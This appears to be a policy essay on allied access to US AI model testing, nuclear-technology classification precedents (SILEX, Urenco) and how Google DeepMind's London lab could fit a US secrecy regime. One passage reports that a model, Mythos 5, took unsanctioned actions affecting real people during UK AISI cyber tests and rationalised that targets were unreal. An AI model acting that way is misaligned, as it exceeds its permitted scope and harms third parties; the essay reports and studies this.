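| Model | Release in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? |
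|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes, with cyber classifiers off |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | Probably not, if the White House request covered them |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Unclear |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | AISI tested it, but perhaps only afterwards |

### What a later start costs a tester

Suppose a developer finishes a model 40 days before its planned release. If both governments start testing right away, each has 40 days. If the United States first tests alone for its full 30 days, AISI has ten days left, and it may have none if the developer is in a hurry.

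Lost time matters most when testers are looking for rare behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs when AISI tested it in July. Behaviour that frequent is hard to miss, but if it happened in one run in a hundred, AISI would have only about a 35% chance of seeing it in 43 runs and would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance. Computers can do many runs at once, so time isn't the only limit on the number of runs, but people still have to design the tests and read what the model did.

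A finding is also less useful if it arrives after release. Before release, a developer can retrain the model or strengthen a filter without affecting anyone outside the company. Afterwards, it may have to withdraw a product that hospitals and banks are using, and it will want much stronger evidence before doing so.

Later access also affects defence. The administration wants to use the first weeks to secure American systems, which is sensible, but British systems then get the same attention later. Much of the software is the same in both countries, so a patch that American agencies obtain from a manufacturer will usually protect Britain too, though it won't help with software that only the National Health Service runs.

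### What a secret threshold prevents an ally from checking

The order didn't settle how to decide which models are covered, a gap that researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) singled out as consequential. Once Britain has a model, it can measure the model's hacking ability itself, but it can't tell whether its score would put the model above the American threshold, or whether the NSA has moved the threshold since the last release.

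That makes it hard to tell a security decision from a commercial or political one. If a company withholds a model from AISI and cites the US review, British officials can't check whether the model qualified for review. They also can't plan, or give a useful answer to a hospital trust that asks whether next spring's model will reach Britain late.

Some of the secrecy is justified. A published benchmark would show hackers which abilities worry the NSA most, and perhaps which ones it has itself. Developers could also train a model to score just below the threshold. Neither reason applies to telling a few cleared British officials what the threshold is. The NSA could do that through GCHQ, its usual partner, and GCHQ could ask permission to tell AISI. The US government could also announce which models it had designated, and when, without revealing any test questions.

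### The case for going first, and for a second tester

The United States has a stronger case for testing first than the official's remark about nationality suggests. A model with its safeguards off might find flaws in US military networks, and Washington has good reason to fix those before any other government, even a trusted one, gets the model. And if Britain gets a model on the first day, Canada and Australia can ask why they should wait.

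AISI's own record is another reason a cautious American official might want to see how a model behaves at home before letting anyone else switch off its safeguards. During the July tests, the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, which was its standard practice at the time, and the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI published an account in August and has since ended the practice.

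All this justifies a head start of days or weeks, but not what happened with Mythos 5.1, when private American organisations had the model and the British government's testers didn't. By then Washington had accepted that people outside government could use it safely, and AISI would have been one more careful user.

The United States would also lose something by keeping AISI out. After the July incident, AISI investigated its own failed test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often convinced itself, on bad grounds, that its targets weren't real. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly. CAISI can use that result in its own tests at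 no cost to American taxpayers.

The two bodies also tend to test for different problems. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over a user's session, while AISI had filed more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. As a hypothetical example, if CAISI catches 70% of serious problems and AISI, working independently, catches 50%, together they catch 85%. The real gain is probably smaller, because the 2024 memorandum encouraged the two bodies to use the same methods, and testers who use the same methods tend to miss the same problems. AISI would be most useful to Washington if it kept some tests that the Americans hadn't designed.

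## When an allied company's own technology becomes classified

The United States can also classify technology that a company in an allied country invented. The clearest examples come from uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, and reactor fuel and many nuclear weapons need a higher share of that isotope. A cheaper way to enrich uranium therefore matters to both power companies and bomb-makers. An Australian company, Silex Systems, invented one method, and the European company Urenco owns another. Both took their technology to the United States under agreements that their governments negotiated.

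### An Australian invention becomes an American secret

Silex Systems' *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology* credits two of the company's scientists, Michael Goldsworthy and Horst Struve, with inventing the process in Sydney. A laser excites the gas molecules that contain uranium-235, which lets a plant separate them from the rest. Silex had been developing the process since 1992. In 1996 it sold USEC, which ran America's enrichment plants, the rights to evaluate and develop it.

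The deal was commercial, but the research would have to go both ways between Australia and the United States. A 1979 nuclear agreement between the two countries didn't allow transfers of Restricted Data or other sensitive nuclear technology (Clinton, 1999, *Message to the Congress Transmitting the Australia-United States Peaceful Nuclear Technology Transfer*). The two governments therefore wrote the *Agreement for Cooperation between Australia and the United States of America* (1999) for this one process. They signed it on 28 October 1999, about three years after the USEC deal, and it then had to go through Congress.

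The agreement allows only research and development in Australia. Building an enrichment plant there would require an amendment, which Clinton said the United States would treat as a new agreement. The government that sends information can decide which categories of people in the other country may see it. If one government breaks the main conditions, the other can demand its data and equipment back, but must pay fair market value for them. Each country may also keep developing similar technology of its own, as long as it doesn't use what the other has sent.

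Silex had sent information to America before the agreement existed. An exchange of notes extended the agreement to any of that information that both governments later judged to be Restricted Data.

They then spent more than a year preparing for the technology to be classified. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office's *Output B Bilateral Safeguards* records that they put security arrangements in place in September 2000 and finished a joint classification guide in May 2001. Silex already had Australian permission to hold the technology when it became classified. Its permit, and its authority to communicate information about the technology, both date from November 2000, according to the Office's *Permits and Authorities Granted, Varied or Revoked* (2022). In June 2001, the US Energy Department announced in the Federal Register that it had classified "certain elements" of the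 process as Restricted Data. By Silex's account, Australia classified the technology in the same month.

American officials had little power over a laboratory in Sydney, so Australian law had to enforce the secrecy. The Australian Government's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation (Safeguards) Amendment Regulations 2000 (No. 2)* (2000) brought the agreement under an existing law, the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation (Safeguards) Act 1987* (2015). The Act makes it an offence to hold controlled items without a permit or to communicate controlled information without authority. An ally without a similar law for AI would probably have to pass one or rely on a contract with the company.

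### Is SILEX the only case?

FAS's *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* called SILEX the only known case in which the US government had used the Atomic Energy Act to classify privately generated information. Other accounts have repeated the claim, but FAS withdrew it after hearing from two officials. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, head of the Energy Department's classification office, knew of at least one other case, involving a different laser method of enrichment. Bryan Siebert, who had held the same job, recalled that in the early 1970s the government had also considered some of the private company KMS Fusion's laser fusion technology to be classified.

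Both men were speaking from memory, but they were in a good position to know. SILEX may still be the only publicly documented case that began with a foreign company. KMS Fusion was American, and Weston-Dawkes didn't name the owner of the other laser method.

The government has also sought out such inventions. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission told "any person" working on isotope separation to notify it once they had demonstrated a process.

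Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) reported that an Energy Department official called the SILEX decision "non-adversarial" and said the owners wouldn't contest it. A 1998 regulation allowed only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy to make such a decision, and required it to be made in writing and with public notice. An older version of the department's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *10 C.F.R. Subpart B*, contains the executive order's ban on classifying information to restrain competition. That ban would matter to an allied company that suspected Washington of protecting an American rival.

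CounterPunch's *Secrets and Shortcuts* (2026) criticizes the public record of the decision for being only five sentences long. The notice is indeed that short, and it gives almost no reasons. The terms of the cooperation are much better documented, because the agreement and Clinton's message are both public.

Silex didn't contest the classification, but it had little to gain by suing because it wanted to sell its process in America, where nobody can run an enrichment plant without the government's approval. Its case therefore doesn't show much about what an unwilling company would do. When Secrecy News reported the decision, no court had ruled on whether the government may constitutionally classify private information in this way.

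### What happened to the company

Under the agreement, Silex's staff need a security clearance to see Restricted Data, and the government of the country receiving the data must investigate them first. People can access sensitive technology that isn't Restricted Data if they need it for their work and acknowledge their duty to protect it. Engineers can't freely publish the classified parts of the process, but neither the agreement nor the company's account shows how many papers Silex held back or whether anyone lost their job.

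In May 2006 Silex signed an exclusive licensing deal with General Electric, subject to government approvals (Dalton 2006, *Silex And GE Sign Agreement On Third Generation Enrichment Technology*). GE-Hitachi later owned 76% of Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), the venture that holds the licence, and the Canadian uranium company Cameco owned 24%, according to Investing News Network's *Cameco, Silex Pen Deal for Uranium Technology*. Silex now owns 51% and Cameco 49%.

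An American venture working with American secrets is therefore entirely foreign-owned. Congress had been stricter with USEC, barring the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US civilian nuclear regulator, from certifying USEC's plants if foreigners owned, controlled or dominated the company (NRC, 1997). Classification evidently didn't stop Silex from finding investors or buying back into its own technology, though governments had to approve the deals.

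Progress has been slow. In 2016 GLE agreed to buy more than 200,000 tonnes of depleted uranium from the US government, to re-enrich at a plant in Paducah, Kentucky. World Nuclear News' *US DOE sells depleted uranium for laser enrichment* reported at the time that construction could start in the "early 2020s". In March 2026 the NRC was still publishing a draft environmental statement for the $1.76 billion plant. It's hard to say how much secrecy contributed to the delay, because the technology was unproven and the plans depended on market conditions.

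The agreement may expire before the plant opens. It lasts 30 years from its entry into force, which was probably in May 2000, the date Silex gives for the signing. The first term would then end in 2030, but the main controls would continue for as long as either country still held the other's technology.

Australia also gained from the agreement, which bans any military use of the technology or of the uranium it produces. Clinton told Congress that SILEX uranium could not go into American warheads or naval reactors, and that the Energy Department would have to make sure other enrichment methods were available for defence. Australia, which has no nuclear weapons, was able to limit what the United States could do with an enrichment plant on American soil because an Australian company owned technology that an American company wanted to use.

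### Urenco's plant in New Mexico

Urenco enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up the company under the Treaty of Almelo, signed in March 1970. France joined the arrangements through the 2005 Treaty of Cardiff, after which Urenco and the French company Areva each owned half of Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which develops and makes the centrifuges. The Cardiff treaty, published by the UK Government, defines classified information to include secrets built into equipment, which makes the centrifuges themselves classified.

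Urenco and its American partners announced plans for a US plant in mid-1989, according to the Dutch government's explanatory memorandum (Tweede Kamer, *Memorie van toelichting*). An interim agreement let Urenco give the American venture the classified information it needed to apply for licences (FCDO, 1990). The four governments signed the full Washington Agreement in July 1992. It took effect in February 1995 (Verdragenbank, *Agreement between the three Governments of the Kingdom of the Netherlands*). The United States treated the agreement as an executive agreement, with no Senate vote, but the Dutch and German parliaments had to approve it.

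The partners first planned to build in Louisiana, then moved the project to New Mexico. The NRC received the application for that site in December 2003 and issued the licence in June 2006. Construction began the same year, 17 years after the first announcement. Power Magazine calls the plant America's only commercial enrichment facility. The plant's licence runs until 2040, according to the NRC's *Louisiana Energy Services (LES)*.

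That position doesn't guarantee government business. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE awards $2.7B for HALEU and LEU enrichment* reports that, of the four companies initially chosen for possible orders of a more highly enriched fuel, only Urenco's American subsidiary didn't get one. Its foreign ownership may have nothing to do with this.

Under US law, some of the data that European centrifuges produce at the plant in New Mexico is Restricted Data, so Urenco might not have been allowed to see how its own machines were performing. The agreement, printed in German, Dutch and English in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (1994), gives Urenco and the three European governments access to this data. It also states that this access isn't a communication of Restricted Data under the section of the Atomic Energy Act on civilian sharing, which allowed the negotiators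 to avoid a full nuclear cooperation agreement.

The 1990 agreement was meant to give US authorities the information they needed to license the plant, but the limits on using the technology are stricter than the limits on access to it. The Europeans allowed the technology into the United States so that the venture could "establish, construct and operate" the plant, and only for peaceful purposes. The agreement gave the US government no general right to build centrifuges of the same design for itself.

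### Getting back only what the company already knew

The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* (2012) shows in detail how such limits can work. It covers any further American plants that use ETC's centrifuges. It excludes the New Mexico plant, but its clause on access to Restricted Data is almost the same as the 1992 agreement's, so the older procedure is probably similar.

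Classified information goes first to the NRC, which gives it an American classification. The NRC may not reduce its protection below the European level without European consent. The US government may not use the information for any purpose outside the agreement, commercial or otherwise, unless the four European governments agree in writing.

Data going back to Europe must not contain anything new to the companies. The check works like this:

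1. The companies write a "Technology Guide" to the classified data they expect the plant to produce, based on their plants elsewhere. It gives normal and extreme values and describes rare breakdowns. The US government must accept it.
2. A US citizen who works for the plant, and whom the NRC has approved, compares the data with the guide before any European receives it.
3. If something falls outside the guide, the US government assesses it. It can consult the Europeans without showing them the data, so that they can try to prove they already know it.
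4. If the data is new, the United States withholds it. If more is likely to follow, the governments must find a way to screen it out or negotiate a full nuclear cooperation agreement.

The NRC also audits a random sample of what the plant has sent. The negotiators considered new data "a remote possibility", which was reasonable because the technology had been running in Europe for decades.

### A dispute about tritium

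The peaceful-use clause has caused an argument over whether reactors that make tritium for American warheads could burn fuel that Urenco had enriched. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, makes the tritium in reactors that also generate electricity.

In *Peaceful Use Restrictions on Uranium Enriched at the Urenco Uranium Enrichment Facility*, a legal memo for a member of Congress, Garvey (2012) found two plausible readings of the Washington Agreement. The agreement restricts the use of the enriched uranium and any "special nuclear material" made with it, such as plutonium. Tritium isn't in that category, so a narrow reading allows a reactor to make it with Urenco's uranium. A broad reading forbids this because the reactor would be using the uranium to help make weapons, but it might also stop Urenco's customers from selling electricity to a military base.

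The Energy Department had consistently taken the cautious position that only American uranium, enriched with American technology, could fuel tritium production. Garvey couldn't tell whether the department thought the law required this or had chosen it as policy. The agreement provides for consultation but no court or arbitrator, and American courts give great weight to their own government's interpretation. If Washington changed its position, the Europeans could object but might have no way to stop it.

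### The two arrangements compared

In the Urenco column, the entries on access and onward transfer come from the 2011 agreement for later plants.

| | SILEX | Urenco's centrifuges in America |
|---|---|---|
| Who classifies? | Each government under its own law, with a joint guide | The Europeans first, then the NRC for information entering the United States |
| Who may own the business? | The agreement sets no limit, but ownership deals needed approval | Urenco owns the New Mexico plant |
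| Who may see the secrets? | For Restricted Data, cleared people in the categories the sender allows | Cleared people whom the responsible agency approves; for US-generated Restricted Data, normally only nationals of the five countries |
| Who may pass them on? | The company can license the process, but both governments must agree before transferred secrets leave the recipient country | ETC can license the technology, but the United States may return it only to the European partners it came from |
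| How do governments settle disputes? | Consultation or negotiation | Consultation |
| How long did it take? | About five years from the USEC deal to classification | 17 years from announcement to construction |

### Would this work for an AI company?

If Congress created an AI equivalent of Restricted Data, or an allied government agreed to classify a company's training method itself, the SILEX sequence would be worth copying. For SILEX, the governments first agreed on the rules, then gave the inventor its permits, and then classified the technology.

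A secret AI method would be much harder to define than the secret in the SILEX agreement, which concerns "the particular process" that one company invented to enrich uranium. A single AI training method may improve a translation tool, a drug-discovery model and a hacking model. If the governments classified that method, they would restrict most of what the AI company did, whereas Silex could still offer its lasers for separating isotopes of other elements.

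A ban on military use would be hard to apply for the same reason. Lawyers could argue about tritium because the fuel used in making it passes through a few known reactors. If an allied company's model helped to write a software library and the Pentagon later used that library, a broad ban would cover that use and a narrow one wouldn't. Such questions could come up every day, and governments consult each other far too slowly to answer them.

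Using enrichment secrets also requires equipment. Someone who stole the SILEX design would still have to build lasers and a plant, which takes years and is hard to hide, whereas stolen model weights can be used immediately. A right to demand the return of transferred technology would do little to protect weights, because they are easy to copy. The SILEX rule on paying fair market value could still be useful if a government ordered a company to stop using a model it had lawfully received.

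It would also be hard to decide what staff who know a classified method could work on afterwards, since clearances would only control who learned it. An engineer can avoid discussing a centrifuge and still use most of what they know in another job. But an AI researcher who learns a better way to train models will find it relevant to almost every later project, and can't easily prove that they aren't using it.

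The "not new" test would protect American secrets but give an AI company little reason to take part. Suppose a London laboratory lends its training system to a US government project, and the project's guide states that large training runs normally waste between 8% and 15% of their computing time on failures. If a run wastes 11%, the result is not new, so the laboratory gets the data. If a run wastes only 3%, the Americans may have found a better method, so they withhold the data, and the laboratory misses the results it would value most. Urenco can accept that because it earns its money by selling enriched uranium, but an AI laboratory would often join such a project to learn something. The laboratory would also learn from the refusal that there was an improvement to look for.

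The guide would also go out of date quickly. Under the 2011 terms, the companies can update it at any time, but the US government must accept each update, which applies only to data produced afterwards.

A laboratory might still want to write a guide. If it later used a method that resembled a classified American one, a dated guide that both governments had accepted before the project began could show that the laboratory already knew the method.

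## Fitting a London laboratory into a US secrecy regime: Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is harder to fit into a secrecy regime than Silex or Urenco, which each brought one technology to America from abroad. An American company already owns it, teams in London and California work on the same family of models, and it has separate agreements with the British and American governments.

### Who owns it and who runs it

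Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, in 2014 and merged it in 2023 with Google Brain, a research group based mainly in California. The result, Google DeepMind, is a division of Google with staff in several countries. The British company inside it is DeepMind Technologies Limited (company number 07386350; Companies House, *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*). Governments clear particular companies and sites, so a clearance for a Google office in Virginia would not cover a laboratory in London.

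The London office is large. Fortune (2026) reported that the staff's bid for union recognition in May covered around 1,000 people. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) put the number at 1,200 in December.

*The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced a change in Google DeepMind's leadership on 5 August. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, stopped running it and became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, now leads the division and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Staff memos quoted by 9to5Google (2026) put Kavukcuoglu in charge of frontier research and of developing Gemini, Google's main family of models.

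According to Constantin's *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (2026), Kavukcuoglu had moved to Mountain View, California, within the past year, and oversight of Gemini moved with him. Employees told Fortune (2026) that the reshuffle pulled DeepMind closer to the rest of Google. Kavukcuoglu was still in charge on 30 November, when Business Standard published *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026).

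If Washington wanted to make part of Gemini secret, it could deal with managers who are already in the United States. For a secret British project in London, the government would have to deal with a laboratory head who works abroad.

### What it has agreed with each government

Since November 2023, DeepMind has let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test its most capable models. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes a memorandum of understanding on research that the two signed in December 2025. DeepMind will share access to its proprietary models, data and ideas, and the two will publish joint reports. They plan to study how to monitor a model's written reasoning, how models affect people's emotions and wellbeing, and how AI might affect the labour market.

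The agreement with CAISI, the American testing body, dates from 5 May 2026. It covers tests before and after a model's release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

Google also does classified work for the Pentagon. It announced a contract in April, and the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* then named it as one of eight companies that will put AI on Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7 networks. Impact Level 6 networks handle secret data, and Impact Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Pentagon didn't mention DeepMind or London. Google could probably do this work by handing a finished model to cleared American staff, so nobody in London would need to see anything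 secret.

Many people in London object anyway. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, stopped work the day after Google announced the contract, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes over union recognition in Britain, to allow a ballot. The company replied that it has acted in good faith and respects employees' right to choose, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Steinhorn's interviewees want a right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds. A secrecy regime would therefore have to allow for people who are eligible for a clearance but don't want one.

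If the US government lawfully classified one of DeepMind's methods, that could also complicate the AISI memorandum, because DeepMind would need American permission to share the method with AISI or write a joint paper about it. Anything AISI already had would still be in Britain under British law, so the US government would have to ask for its return.

### Why an American owner doesn't bring an American clearance

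eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the regulation at 32 CFR 117.9, requires a company to exist under American law and be located in the United States or its territories to receive an American facility clearance. DeepMind Technologies Limited meets neither condition, regardless of who owns it.

A government agency or an already cleared contractor also has to sponsor the company, which can't apply for a clearance on its own. The company must need the information for an American or foreign government requirement, and its senior manager and two security officers need personal clearances. The government considers parent and subsidiary companies separately, but if it decides the parent needs a clearance too, the parent's must be at least as high as the subsidiary's. The government decides separately whether to let a company store classified information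 on site.

The rules for people are just as restrictive for a London laboratory. An executive order limits security clearances to US citizens, according to ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens*. The exception is a limited access authorisation, described in *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which supervises security at American contractors. The authorisation goes no higher than Secret, covers one programme or project, and ends when that work ends. Before applying, the employer needs a foreign disclosure decision or an approved export licence.

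ClearanceJobs describes these authorisations as rare. The person must have an unusual skill or urgently needed expertise, and the government must generally show that nobody with a clearance is available. One British expert in training large models might well qualify, but fifty of their colleagues seem unlikely to.

DCSA also bars contractors from posting a foreign national outside the United States on a programme that involves classified access. So a British engineer who moved to California might get an authorisation for a Secret project, but Google couldn't send that engineer home to London to continue working on it.

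### BAE Systems in reverse

Some foreign companies do a great deal of classified work for the US government. The best-known example is BAE Systems, Inc., the American subsidiary of Britain's largest defence company. It can hold a facility clearance because it is an American company located in the United States. It also needs a special security agreement to address its British ownership.

The US government calls this problem foreign ownership, control or influence. It exists when a foreign interest has the power to direct an American company's affairs in a way that could expose secrets or harm a classified contract, according to eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* sets out the usual remedies for a company that a foreign owner effectively controls:

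| | Special security agreement | Proxy agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner keeps | A voice in running the business, through one or two directors with no access to secrets | Approval of five matters, such as a merger, a bankruptcy filing or the sale of most assets |
| Who guards the secrets | A committee of cleared directors who are US citizens | Three cleared US citizens with no earlier ties to the business, who vote the owner's shares |
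| What the company may see | The most sensitive kinds of secret may need a special finding by the agency | No limit because of foreign ownership |
| How long it lasts | Five years | Five years |

The most sensitive kinds of classified information include Top Secret information, Restricted Data and special access programmes. Congress no longer requires a special finding for many subsidiaries of British companies.

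These remedies protect secrets inside American companies that have foreign owners, so they would not help DeepMind Technologies Limited, a British company in London owned by Google. Google could appoint cleared American directors, but that would not change the laboratory's nationality or location.

The remedies could matter if Google set up a new American company for secret AI. Google would be wise to own the company directly. If DeepMind Technologies Limited were the parent, officials might have to treat the new company as foreign-controlled, even though Google ultimately owned it.

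In May 2026 the Pentagon proposed extending these ownership checks to defence contracts with no classified work, in the Federal Register's *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2026). Officials could also apply the rule to some commercial contracts, according to Venable's *Foreign-Owned Defense Firms Take Note* (2026). Under the rule, an independent British AI company that sold unclassified models to the Pentagon through an American subsidiary might face the same scrutiny as BAE.

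### The British rules

American ownership is less of an obstacle on the British side. The Ministry of Defence examines foreign ownership when it clears a site and can demand safeguards, but an American parent doesn't rule a company out. A consortium led by the American company Lockheed Martin managed the warhead site at Aldermaston until 2021.

As in the United States, a company can't clear itself. A British government body or a cleared contractor sponsors the site for a particular piece of work, and the site must then meet government standards for its building, staff and computers. Individuals need Security Check clearance for regular access to SECRET material and Developed Vetting for TOP SECRET. Vetting officers usually expect about five years' residence in Britain for Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting. Clearance doesn't generally require citizenship, although some posts do.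 An Italian engineer who has lived in London for years can therefore hold a British clearance, which the American system wouldn't allow.

British secrecy law may not fully cover DeepMind staff in London who work only for the Pentagon. Several offences in the *Official Secrets Act 1989* apply to Crown servants and government contractors who make damaging disclosures, and carry up to two years in prison. These staff would count as "government contractors" only if a minister certified their work as part of an arrangement to which a foreign government is a party. Without that certificate, the main penalty for a careless leak might be dismissal.

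The *National Security Act 2023* is much tougher, but it deals with spying. Someone who discloses protected information for a foreign power, with a purpose that harms British interests, can go to prison for life. A separate trade-secrets offence carries up to fourteen years. The Act has no exemption for friendly countries, so a London engineer who secretly gave DeepMind's training code to an American agency could be committing a crime. If Google consented, the trade-secrets offence wouldn't apply.

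The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* lets ministers review deals that could threaten national security. AI is one of seventeen sectors in which a buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company. The Act doesn't cover Google's purchase of DeepMind, which predates it. But ministers can also review transfers of assets, which include "ideas, information or techniques", and in 2022 they used this power to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision technology to a Chinese company. If Google moved a London method to a new American subsidiary, ministers could call in the transfer. Google would argue that it already controlled the method, so nobody had acquired anything, and it might win. Ministers also can't use the Act to stop researchers from taking jobs in California.

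The *Patents Act 1977* and British export controls could also apply. The Act lets the government forbid publication of a patent application if it would harm national security, and a British resident usually has to file such an application in Britain before filing abroad. Export controls cover listed military and dual-use technology, including when it is sent by email. They apparently contain no general entry for model weights, so they might cover a sonar model but not Gemini. Releasing British classified material to a foreign company needs separate approval from the Ministry of Defence.

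All this gives Britain many ways to protect a method that DeepMind has agreed to keep secret. But Britain has no obvious way to classify a method against the company's will, because it has no law for AI like the nuclear law that Australia applied to Silex.

### Whose secret would it be?

Originator control gives much power to the state that produced a piece of information. For DeepMind's work, which state that is would depend on who paid for the work and under what contract, and only indirectly on where the researchers were based. The entries below are inferences from the American and British rules.

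| Work done in London | Probable originator | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A training method that Google pays for | Neither state | It is a trade secret, and neither government can simply stamp it |
| Improvements to a classified US model under a Pentagon contract | United States | London staff may need American permission to read their own results |
| A tool built for the British armed forces | United Kingdom | Managers in California need British permission to see it |
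| Joint research with AISI | Britain for AISI's part, with DeepMind owning the rest | The United States must protect whatever AISI gives it in confidence |
| A project that both governments fund | Both, if their agreement provides for it | Each may need the other's consent to release results |

Most of DeepMind's work falls in the first row, where its position is strongest. The United States could try to change that by funding the next stage of the work. A contract produces information "for" the government. If DeepMind then mixed the results into its general code, it could be hard to tell which parts were American secrets.

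Britain could do the same. If the Ministry of Defence funded a London project first, it would become the originator of the results, and the US government would have to ask for them. That might be Britain's cheapest way to get something to bargain with.

### How far each country accepts the other's clearances

Britain and the United States accept each other's vetting, but neither gives the other's citizens automatic access. An American contractor that wants to use a British site asks the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) to confirm the site's clearance with the British authorities. The request must state the clearance level and the contract or project. DCSA requires all such checks to go through government channels, and the contractor has to repeat them every year. The contractor also needs an export authorisation before it negotiates or awards the contract.

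Personnel clearances work in much the same way. The British government vets an engineer and vouches for them, and the American government can rely on that without repeating the investigation. This saves months, but access still requires a need to know and a foreign disclosure decision.

The British and American systems work poorly together for people of other nationalities. Britain can vet an Italian engineer, who would usually still need written American approval to see American secrets. NATO is more flexible with its own secrets, and lets a citizen of any member country see them for a single contract if their government certifies their clearance. That would cover many of the Europeans in a London laboratory but not the Australians, and it doesn't apply to American national secrets.

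### An invented team of 100

Suppose the London laboratory that was asked to improve Meridian, the invented Secret model, has a team of 100 people. The table shows how many of them could work on it if the rule admitted only Americans, then Britons too, then Australians, and finally citizens of all the Five Eyes countries. The mix of nationalities is made up, and a real team's could be quite different.

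| Citizenship | Staff | US-only | US–UK | AUKUS | Five Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| British and American | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| British only | 38 | 0 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| British and one outside the Five Eyes | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Australian | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Canadian | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| New Zealand | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| EU only | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
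| Other | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eligible by citizenship | 100 | 10 | 56 | 60 | 66 |
| Cleared and willing, at 80% | | 8 | 45 | 48 | 53 |

Extending eligibility to British citizens adds 46 people, and extending it to the rest of the Five Eyes adds only ten more. A good US-UK agreement would therefore give a London laboratory most of the benefit of a five-country agreement. Neither would make the 34 people from the EU and elsewhere eligible.

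The 80% allows for people who fail vetting or refuse to take part. If staff feel as strongly about military work as the union campaign suggests, the share might be nearer 60%, which would leave about 34 people under a US–UK rule. A Top Secret project would probably be stricter about second nationalities. Excluding the eight people who hold both British and outside citizenship would cut the US–UK total from 45 to about 38.

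Headcount also understates the damage, because some knowledge is held by very few people. Suppose only three of the 100 understand how to restart a failed training run, and that having this knowledge is unrelated to nationality. If eight people remain, the chance that all three are gone is about 78%. The chance is about 16% if 45 remain and 10% if 53 remain.

The US-only column is also generous, because the ten Americans work for a British company that can't hold an American facility clearance. They would probably have to join one of Google's American companies and work either in the United States or at a site in Britain that the US government controls. The Five Eyes column has a different weakness, which is that the intelligence partnership doesn't authorise a company to employ Canadians on an American weapons or AI project. American officials would have to approve disclosure to Canada and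 New Zealand separately.

### Five ways to arrange it

| Arrangement | Legal step | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the secret work to the US | An agency sponsors one of Google's American companies, and Google transfers what London knows | Most of the London team drops out | The people who understand the work stay behind |
| Wall off a US-only unit | Google creates a separately cleared American company | Duplicate staff and computers | The unit leaks hints, or falls behind the main laboratory |
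| Classify in both countries | The governments agree on a joint guide, and Britain enforces it by contract or a new law | DeepMind can't freely publish or sell the method | The governments disagree about when to end the secrecy |
| Clear a joint site in London | British site clearance, an American disclosure decision and a minister's certificate | A very secure building that many staff can't enter | Washington changes a marking and work stops |
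| Leave London outside | None for London, but Google must keep secrets off shared systems | The secret project loses London's expertise | London finds the same method and publishes it |

Moving the work to the United States is the easiest option for Google, because it already employs Americans with security clearances and the managers responsible for Gemini are in California. British engineers who agreed to move could apply for limited access to classified information, but the authorisation would last only for one project, and they would need to wait years for citizenship before qualifying for a higher level of access. Many of the engineers would also have reasons to stay, including families in London and other job offers.

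A walled-off unit could stay closer to the rest of the laboratory. Google could borrow BAE's methods, such as a plan for controlling technology, rules on visits, and monitoring of calls and email. The unit could use London's research but couldn't share anything secret in return. BAE's British directors accept that they can't see everything their American subsidiary does. Researchers who are used to reading each other's code would find such limits harder to accept, and the unit would probably work more slowly if it couldn't ask London for help when a training run failed. A manager who worked on both sides might also reveal something secret just by telling London to stop trying an approach.

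Parallel classification, as with SILEX, would treat Britain as a partner and let it decide which of its own people to clear. But Britain would need DeepMind's consent or a new Act of Parliament. DeepMind would have little reason to consent unless it was paid, because a secret training method can't easily go into a product sold around the world. The two governments would also have different interests. If a Chinese company published something similar, Britain might want to declassify the method at once so that DeepMind could use it freely, while the United States might prefer not to confirm that it works.

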